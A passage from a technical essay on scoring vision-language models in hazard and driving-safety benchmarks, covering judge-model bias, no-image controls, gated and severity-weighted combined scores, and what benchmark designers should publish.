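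The four judge models in *What Users Leave Unsaid* had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with each other on 250 answers, but still disagreed on some. Most of the disagreements came from judges that matched keywords too literally or were too generous. Literal keyword matching is also ROUGE's main fault, so replacing ROUGE with a judge model reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it.

A judge may also score answers from its own model family too highly, as the Google judge in the construction study may have done. *Beyond Entity Recognition* found no sign of this in its three judges, which all ranked the models in the same order. It is still an easy precaution to choose a judge from a family that isn't being tested, as the study of unusual driving situations did with DeepSeek-V3.

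### A hazard score that followed the scenery

Another way to use the image is to measure its similarity to text directly. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns both images and text into embeddings that can be compared by cosine similarity. Some researchers use this to train simulated cars, treating an image's similarity to descriptions of danger as a warning signal.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested one such score on a simulated racing car. It uses four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The score starts from the difference:

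margin = mean cosine with the safe captions − mean cosine with the danger captions

The resulting safety score fell about 20 steps before the car hit something, which looked like hazard detection. The driving programs never received the score, so it couldn't have influenced their behaviour. But further tests pointed to a different cause:

- The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and only 0.34 when it was close, and the smaller figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
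- Negating the safe captions barely changed the drop, from 0.53 to 0.51.
- Replacing the captions with descriptions of unrelated scenes turned the drop into a rise.
- A score based only on what all eight captions had in common, with no distinction between safe and dangerous, kept 73% of the effect.

All of this is consistent with the score measuring how much the picture looks like a racing car on a track. A car about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so the view changes before any obstacle is near.

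Tetteh and Fleming also trained cars in another simulator with a reward that depended on the score. These cars had a catastrophe rate of 0.192, compared with 0.281 for cars trained without it. But replacing the score with a constant gave a rate of 0.176, so the improvement didn't require any information from the picture.

The detailed tests covered one version of CLIP and one racing environment, and a larger version gave higher danger scores before a collision. The result is still a reason for caution about similarity scores such as SemScore, which also rise when two texts share a setting.

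### The no-image control

A direct way to find out how much a score depends on the picture is to run every model twice, once with the image and once without it. The questions, instructions and scoring method must stay the same. Then:

image gain = score with the image − score without the image

For GPT-4o on DriveBench's planning questions, the gain is 2.54 points by the judge and 0.12 by ROUGE-L. InternVL2's gain by the judge is 18.71, but its score with the image is 22 points lower than GPT-4o's, so the larger gain doesn't make it the better model. A benchmark should therefore report both scores and the gain separately for each kind of question.

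Qwen2-VL-72B's judged score on prediction fell from 49.35 to 5.57 when black images replaced the real ones, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Qwen may have relied more on the images, or it may have refused to answer when they were black. Counting refusals, or repeating the test with an instruction to give a best guess, would help show which happened.

A stricter control is to train a model on the benchmark's questions without any pictures, so that it can learn which answers are common. Marcu and colleagues did this with the language model Vicuna-7B, which scored 38.8% on Lingo-Judge. Their own model, which is based on a version of Vicuna and was given five video frames, scored 60.8%. When it was given the frames but hadn't been trained on LingoQA's data, it scored only 33.6%, less than the Vicuna-7B trained without pictures.

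The simplest control is a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for each kind of task, which requires no model. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of warehouse hazards, reports this baseline. On whether people were operating equipment correctly, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.5 and 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.7. The highest score on that task, 0.82, came from LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small model that did little better than the baseline at recognising details in the pictures. On fire monitoring, the baseline scored 0.49 and the leading models scored more than 0.80, so those questions were a much better test of whether a model had understood the scene.

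A small gain from adding the image isn't always a fault. IDKB's question about when a driver may use a lane marked for another direction tests knowledge of the rules, so a model with that knowledge could answer it without a picture. But if models do equally well without the image on a question about what is dangerous in a particular scene, their scores aren't evidence that they can recognise the hazard.

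## How to build and report a combined score

Benchmark designers who combine an overlap score with an embedding score have to put the two on one scale, choose weights, and decide what score to give a dangerous answer. They should scale first, because scaling changes how much a given weight affects the combined score. In the formulas below, R is an answer's scaled overlap score, E is its scaled embedding score, and w is the weight of E.

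### A common scale

*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) combines existing scores by fitting them to human ratings. It first clips each score to its valid range, then rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. This simple rescaling doesn't remove the credit that an embedding score gives for staying on topic. If unrelated answers in a driving benchmark get a SemScore of 0.35, they still get about 0.35 after rescaling.

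A floor and a ceiling measured on the benchmark itself solve this problem. The floor is the average score of answers paired with the wrong references. The ceiling is the average score of a second expert's answers, written without seeing the first expert's. Then:

scaled score = (raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor), limited to the range 0 to 1

Suppose the floor and ceiling are 0.12 and 0.42 for ROUGE-1, and 0.35 and 0.75 for SemScore. The table applies these limits to three answers about the crosswalk. The ROUGE-1 values are real, but the SemScores are invented.

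| Answer | ROUGE-1 | R | SemScore | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Brake to a halt; someone is walking across the road ahead." | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B: "Do not slow down or stop before the crosswalk because no pedestrian is crossing." | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| "Slow down and stop the music because a baby is sleeping." | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The wrong references should come from questions of the same kind. If a question about a junction is paired with a reference about tyre pressure, the floor will be too low, and any answer about junctions will score above it.

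The ceiling is valid only if the second expert is right and good answers are all about equally close to the reference. A language model's rewording of the reference is a cheaper substitute, but it keeps the reference's content and so probably sets the ceiling too high. Rewordings are still useful for checking human raters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) mixed reworded human replies and random replies into the material their raters saw. The raters gave the rewordings the highest marks and the random replies the lowest.

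Scaling also changes the weights. In this example, equal weights on R and E are equivalent to weights of 57% on raw ROUGE-1 and 43% on raw SemScore, because ROUGE-1 has the narrower range. If the floor and ceiling are very close, scaling mostly magnifies noise. With a floor of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.20, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes a scaled difference of 0.20. The combined score should leave out any metric that barely separates an expert's answer from a mismatched one.

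### Counting ROUGE once

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L should share one weight. Designers can use either score as R or average the two. Giving each score a full weight put LLaVA-OneVision-7B ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SafeDrive228K. When Winata and colleagues used a program to choose the weights for question answering, it often dropped one of two closely correlated ROUGE scores.

### Fitting the weights

Yu and colleagues weighted a judge model's marks in their home-hazard benchmark at 0.7 for accuracy, 0.2 for conciseness and 0.1 for coherence, reasoning that missing a hazard is worse than describing it clumsily. That reasoning is sound, but it would justify an accuracy weight of 0.8 equally well. With 0.7, InternVL2.5-26B scores 73.2 on open questions and Ovis2.5-9B scores 73.0, although InternVL2.5-26B's accuracy is 5.6 points lower. Ovis2.5-9B would rank higher if the accuracy weight exceeded about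 0.71 and the other two weights kept their proportions.

Expert ratings give a better basis. Experts rate a sample of single answers for whether they are correct and safe, and the designers choose the weight that agrees best with those ratings, h:

best w = the w from 0 to 1 that maximises the correlation between wE + (1 − w)R and h

With two scores, a program can try every weight in steps of 0.05. Winata and colleagues had more scores to combine, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next weights to try based on earlier results. They also tried boosted trees, which can learn more complicated rules. The table shows agreement with people on 17,909 answers that the researchers did not use for fitting. METEOR also counts synonyms as shared words.

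| Score | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.454 |
| METEOR | 0.494 |
| Equal-weight mean of all the scores | 0.449 |
| Fitted weighted mean | 0.512 |
| Boosted trees | 0.536 |

The equal-weight mean was worse than either single score. Fitting helped only slightly. Ignoring ties, METEOR put about 75% of pairs in the same order as people did, and the boosted trees about 77%. On the smallest of the four datasets, with 210 test answers, ROUGE-L alone beat both fitted combinations.

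A fitted rule can also fail on new material. Subasic and colleagues trained several combinations on conversations written by professional script writers, then applied them unchanged to two other collections. The figures are Pearson correlations with human ratings of how closely each reply matched the content of a reference reply.

| Score | Original conversations | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
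| Embedding cosine alone | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 alone | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Linear combination | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was best on the original conversations and worst on the other two datasets. The linear combination did much better on those two, although it barely improved on the embedding cosine on the original conversations. But when people rated style rather than content, it fell from 0.50 to 0.28 on LLM Arena, where ROUGE-1 alone got 0.51. A simple formula is safer than a complicated one, but it still has to be tested.

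For a safety benchmark, the test set should contain only questions and models that were not used to fit the weights. If answers from the same model appear in both the fitting and test sets, the weights may suit that model's style. Lingo-Judge had trouble with FUYU's long answers, and a combined score could also have trouble with a new style.

The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 independently rated answers, a measured correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. With 1,000, the interval is 0.45 to 0.55. A hundred ratings might be enough to show that a score is useless, but not to reliably distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7.

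### Why averaging can't rescue a dangerous answer

The weighted mean allows a high value on one score to make up for a low value on the other. Two stricter forms allow less of this:

weighted mean = wE + (1 − w)R

geometric mean = E^w × R^(1 − w)

minimum = the smaller of E and R

The geometric mean is 0 if either score is 0. The minimum ignores the better score completely. Here are the crosswalk answers with w = 0.7:

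| Answer | Weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| B (dangerous) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Sleeping baby (irrelevant) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The stricter forms handle the irrelevant answer better because its two scores differ. They don't correct answer B's high score, because all three results must lie between E and R, and both are high. The minimum even widens B's lead over answer A, because it penalizes A for its unusual wording.

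Any other rule that rewards higher scores would also put B first, because B scores higher than A on both measures. Winata and colleagues tried a different kind of product, a weighted sum of pairs of scores multiplied together, and found that the plain weighted sum generally agreed better with people's judgments.

### Adding a gate

A gate is a check that an answer must pass before similarity earns it any credit:

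S = g(wE + (1 − w)R)

Here g is 0 if the answer contradicts the reference or misses a required fact, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the question is what the driver should do, so the only required fact is that the driver should stop or give way.

| Answer | Gate's finding | g | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | States the required fact | 1 | wE_A + (1 − w)R_A |
| B | Contradicts the reference | 0 | 0 |
| "Slow down and be careful because the road ahead may be dangerous." | Misses the required fact | 0 | 0 |
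| "Give way." | States the required fact | 1 | wE_G + (1 − w)R_G |

Answer A now beats answer B at every weight, as long as A's combined similarity is above 0. The result no longer depends on whether the embedding model responds to "not".

"Give way" is still a problem. It passes, but it shares no words with the reference and may have a low embedding score, so S could be close to 0. One remedy is to give every passing answer a fixed credit, k, and let similarity decide only the rest:

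S = g(k + (1 − k)(wE + (1 − w)R))

With k = 0.5, every answer that passes gets at least 0.5. The higher k is, the closer the average score comes to the share of answers that pass.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) uses a softer gate to grade reasoning steps. A step gets the weighted mean of seven marks if its marks for logic and factuality are both at least 0.5. Otherwise, it gets the lower of those two marks. Good marks elsewhere therefore can't offset a factual error, but a failed step can still get up to 0.5, which is more than some passing steps get. The gate had no measurable effect when used as a reward for training a model, though that result doesn't test its use for scoring. In a safety benchmark, a score of zero for a failed answer is easier to interpret.

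### Entailment models, checklists and judges

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses one to grade answers by checking whether the answer entails the reference, and combines the result with word matching. In principle, this handles paraphrases and harmless extra detail well.

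Requiring an answer to entail the whole reference is too strict for safety answers. Answer A fails this test because it doesn't mention a crosswalk. Entailment is also too lenient about additions. "Slow down and stop before the crosswalk because a pedestrian is crossing, then reverse" entails the whole reference and may not contradict any of it.

A checklist can deal with both problems. Experts list the facts an answer must contain and the actions it must not recommend, and a model checks each item separately. For the crosswalk, the answer must recommend stopping or giving way and must not recommend driving on or reversing. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) similarly breaks the reference for a long answer into weighted scoring points and gives critical ones a weight of 3. A judge model then gives a point a penalty of 1 if the answer conflicts with it, even implicitly. A gate could set g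 to 0 whenever a critical point is penalized or missing.

The checking step shouldn't rely on similarity. *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating science teaching materials, counts a sentence of evidence as matched if its cosine similarity to any reference sentence is at least 0.65. This may be good enough to find related evidence, but a safety gate that worked this way could miss reversed instructions, as the program Frias audited did.

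A judge model can apply the checklist and also flag dangers that nobody listed. It should return a yes or no for each item, with the words that support it, rather than a general mark out of 10, so that a person can see why an answer failed.

### When the gate is wrong

Every gate will pass some bad answers and block some good ones. Suppose a model gives 940 acceptable answers and 60 dangerous ones. A gate that blocks 90% of the dangerous answers and 5% of the acceptable ones will give a zero to 54 dangerous answers and 47 acceptable ones, so nearly half of the zeros would be mistakes.

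Designers can measure both error rates on answers that experts have checked, including deliberate reversals, wrong numbers and swaps of left and right. If a is the share of bad answers that pass and b is the share of good answers that the gate blocks, a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives:

true share of good answers = (share that passed − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, 899 of the 1,000 answers pass, and the correction gives (0.899 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 0.94, which is the correct value. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. If the gate often blocks one model's style of answer, the correction will be wrong for that model, so the error rates should be checked for each model.

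### Weighting errors by harm

A gate that returns only 0 or 1 treats forgetting a wet road like forgetting a child who is about to step off the kerb. Experts could instead give each possible error a harm value h, from 0 for harmless to 1 for life-threatening:

g = 1 − (largest h among the answer's errors)

If leaving out the wet road has a harm value of 0.2, the answer keeps 80% of its similarity score. Leaving out the child has a harm value of 1, so the answer scores 0.

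Radiologists have used similar scales for some time. *FineRadScore* (2024) rates each error in a report from 1, for an error that requires no action, to 4, for an emergency. The report's score is the highest rating given to any of its errors, so correct lines can't offset a serious mistake. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives the example of a tumour described as 4 cm instead of 8 cm, a one-digit error that could change the treatment.

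There is some evidence that weighting errors by severity improves agreement with experts. *CRIMSON* (2026) compared scores with six radiologists' counts of significant errors in 50 cases. An error count agreed with the radiologists' counts better than CRIMSON's main score did, and a severity-weighted error count agreed best.

However, experts don't always agree on severity. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted errors that they meant to be significant into 300 reports, and two radiologists checked each report. In total, the radiologists logged 1,582 errors but rated only 29% of them significant. They disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed. Safety experts should therefore mark errors and harm separately, and the designers should publish how well the experts agreed on each. Their level of agreement is also a sensible target for an automatic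 score.

Severity can be reported separately from the combined score. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) had three doctors rate every wrong option in 169 radiology questions as low, moderate or high severity, and kept those ratings separate from accuracy. For a driving benchmark, "3% of answers contained a life-threatening error" is easier to act on than a drop in the combined score from 0.71 to 0.69.

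### Using disagreement to choose answers for review

People can't read every answer, but the two scores can help them choose which ones to read. A program calculates the gap |E − R| for each answer and sends those with a large gap to a person or judge model. The gap is 0.90 for the sleeping baby and 0.33 for answer A.

Answer B has a gap of only 0.10, so this rule would probably miss it. The only protection against such shared errors is to check a random sample of the answers on which the scores agree. If 2% of those answers are dangerous, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the true rate could still be about 2%.

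The two groups need separate averages. Suppose 10% of answers have a large gap, and experts rate 200 answers from each group. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.1 times the large-gap average plus 0.9 times the other average. Pooling the 400 ratings would give the large-gap answers 50% of the weight instead of 10%.

Yu and colleagues show why human ratings are worth collecting. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on home hazards and used three judge models to score its open-ended answers before and after training. The judge models' scores rose by 9.3 to 11.2 points, while human ratings rose by 2.4 points.

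Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show how to correct for this kind of bias when comparing two models. Experts rate both models' answers to a random sample of L questions, and the automatic score covers those and U further questions. With dₕ for the difference between the models in human ratings and dₘ for the difference in automatic scores:

estimated lead = λ × (mean dₘ on the U questions) + mean of (dₕ − λdₘ) on the L questions

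The second part measures the automatic score's error and removes it. Suppose model 1 leads by 0.06 in automatic score on the unrated questions. On the rated questions, it leads by 0.05 in automatic score but by only 0.01 in human ratings. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.06 + (0.01 − 0.05), or 0.02.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automatic score is poor. The best λ depends on how closely dₘ follows dₕ, and can be estimated from the rated sample. When U is much larger than L, the automatic score saves a share of about r² of the human ratings, where r is the correlation between dₕ and dₘ. A correlation of 0.3 saves only 9% of the ratings, and 0.6 saves 36%. Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation. The rated sample must be random, so answers chosen for their large gaps can't simply be added to it.

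### Reporting separate scores

*SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on photographs from construction sites. For 2,200 multiple-choice questions, it reports accuracy and macro-recall, which gives rare types of hazard the same weight as common ones. For 1,114 open descriptions, GPT-4o judges whether the model was right about the presence of a hazard and separately scores the quality of its description. The overall score is the unweighted mean of these four measures.

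| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 55.8 | 40.3 |
| Macro-recall | 65.8 | 53.7 |
| Hazard detection | 67.6 | 79.9 |
| Description quality | 48.4 | 62.5 |
| Overall | 59.4 | 59.1 |

Gemini is much better at choosing the type of hazard from a list, and Qwen is much better at noticing and describing hazards unaided, but their overall scores are almost equal. Someone who wants a model to inspect a site would probably choose Qwen.

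Even a hazard detection score combines two different errors, missed hazards and false alarms. Most of the serious failures by Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, were missed hazards. Kimi-K2.5 more often described a plausible hazard that didn't match the reference, or raised an alarm in a safe scene. People can be injured when a system misses a hazard, and they learn to ignore it when it raises false alarms. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend distinguishing the two errors. They also recommend reporting results by month and site as well as overall.

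Separate scores still need exact definitions. In one printed example, the reference describes gaps in safety netting, but the model describes tangled cables and an unstable box. The judge gave full marks for detection and 4 out of 5 for quality, for a final score of 0.875. The printed reference may be a mistake, since the next example has the same one. If it is correct, the model got credit for finding the wrong hazard. Listing the netting gaps as a fact the answer must contain would have prevented this.

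Li and Liu (2026) reject a combined score in *EviSafe*. Their 1,181 scenarios mostly test a model's choice to answer, warn or refuse, but physical hazards are one of the eight subjects. Each model answers the user normally, reports the evidence for its decision in a fixed format, and answers again after the researchers change the text or picture, for example by removing the danger. A judge model scores the decision, the evidence and the response to the change separately.

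They argue that "evidence quality must not compensate for unsafe behavior", and their results support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right decision in 44.0% of scenarios and scored 69.1 for evidence, while Qwen3-VL-4B made the right decision in 52.8% and scored 60.2. Averaging the two measures would make the models almost equal, at 56.6 and 56.5. But when the right response was to warn or refuse, Gemini gave an ordinary answer 54.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for Qwen.

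The separate scores also show when a model makes the right decision with incomplete or wrong evidence. Across 11 models, this happened in 29.8% of results, and only 9.8% had both the decision and the evidence right. For hazard questions, the equivalent would be to score the recommended action separately from the hazard the model gives as its reason.

Both benchmarks depend on judge models, which both teams checked against people. Cui and colleagues had two people mark 60 descriptions, and the judge agreed with them on hazard detection in 88% to 90% of cases. Li and Liu checked 200 records, and the judge matched people on 92.5% of decisions but only 84.3% of evidence marks, so the separate scores aren't equally reliable.

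### When one simple score is enough

A single simple score has no weights for designers to adjust after seeing the results, and it is easy to check. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) describes simple word-based measures as useful baselines because they are transparent and reproducible.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a simple, precise scoring rule. An answer scores 1 if it contains the whole reference as an unbroken run of tokens and is no longer than five times the reference's length or the reference's length plus 15 tokens, whichever is greater. Otherwise, its score is the F-score of the tokens it shares with the reference. An answer counts as correct if it scores 0.8 or above.

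This rule would work well for scoring the name of a road sign. For advice, it would count "do not stop" as correct when the reference is "stop", and a cyclist on the right as correct when the reference has the cyclist on the left. A simple score can still track one model's advice over time, alongside a separate check for dangerous answers.

If a combined score doesn't beat its best component on held-out expert ratings, designers should publish the component instead. The gain from 0.58 to 0.59 that Subasic and colleagues found on their own conversations would hardly justify the extra choices that combining scores requires.

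### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the total and to try a different one. For a gated score, that means publishing:

- the average of each component before and after scaling, with the floors and ceilings
- the weights, how the designers chose them, and the agreement with experts on held-out questions and models
- the ROUGE package, version, tokeniser and stemming setting, and whether the score is recall or F
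- the exact embedding model, its version and its length limit
- the gate's checklist or instructions, its two error rates, and the share of answers it blocked for each model
- the scores without the picture
- the single answers and their scores, if the licence allows it

Every lead should have a confidence interval. For two models that answer the same n questions, take the difference in score on each question and let s be the standard deviation of those differences. The 95% interval is then:

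mean difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

If s is 0.25 and n is 1,000, the margin is 0.015, so a lead of 0.01 could easily be chance. The formula assumes that questions are independent. When a benchmark asks ten questions about one video, the designers should resample whole videos instead, recalculate the difference each time, and report the middle 95% of the results.

A confidence interval doesn't cover the choice of weights. If one model leads by x on the overlap score and another leads by y on the embedding score, they tie at:

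w = x / (x + y)

Designers can calculate this for each pair of neighbouring models, or print the ranking at several weights between 0 and 1. If a model's first place depends on the weight, they should note this in the table. For example, LLaVA-OneVision-7B ranks first on SafeDrive228K only at weights below 0.39.

Explaining what a gap between scores means also helps readers. *LuxMT Technical Report* (2026), on a translation system for Luxembourgish, converts score differences into estimated agreement with people about which system is better. For example, a one-point lead on BLEURT-20 corresponds to 78.5% agreement. A safety benchmark would need its own expert ratings to do this, but readers could then tell whether a two-point lead is likely to matter. The LuxMT report also moves overlap scores to an appendix because they are unreliable for comparing systems.
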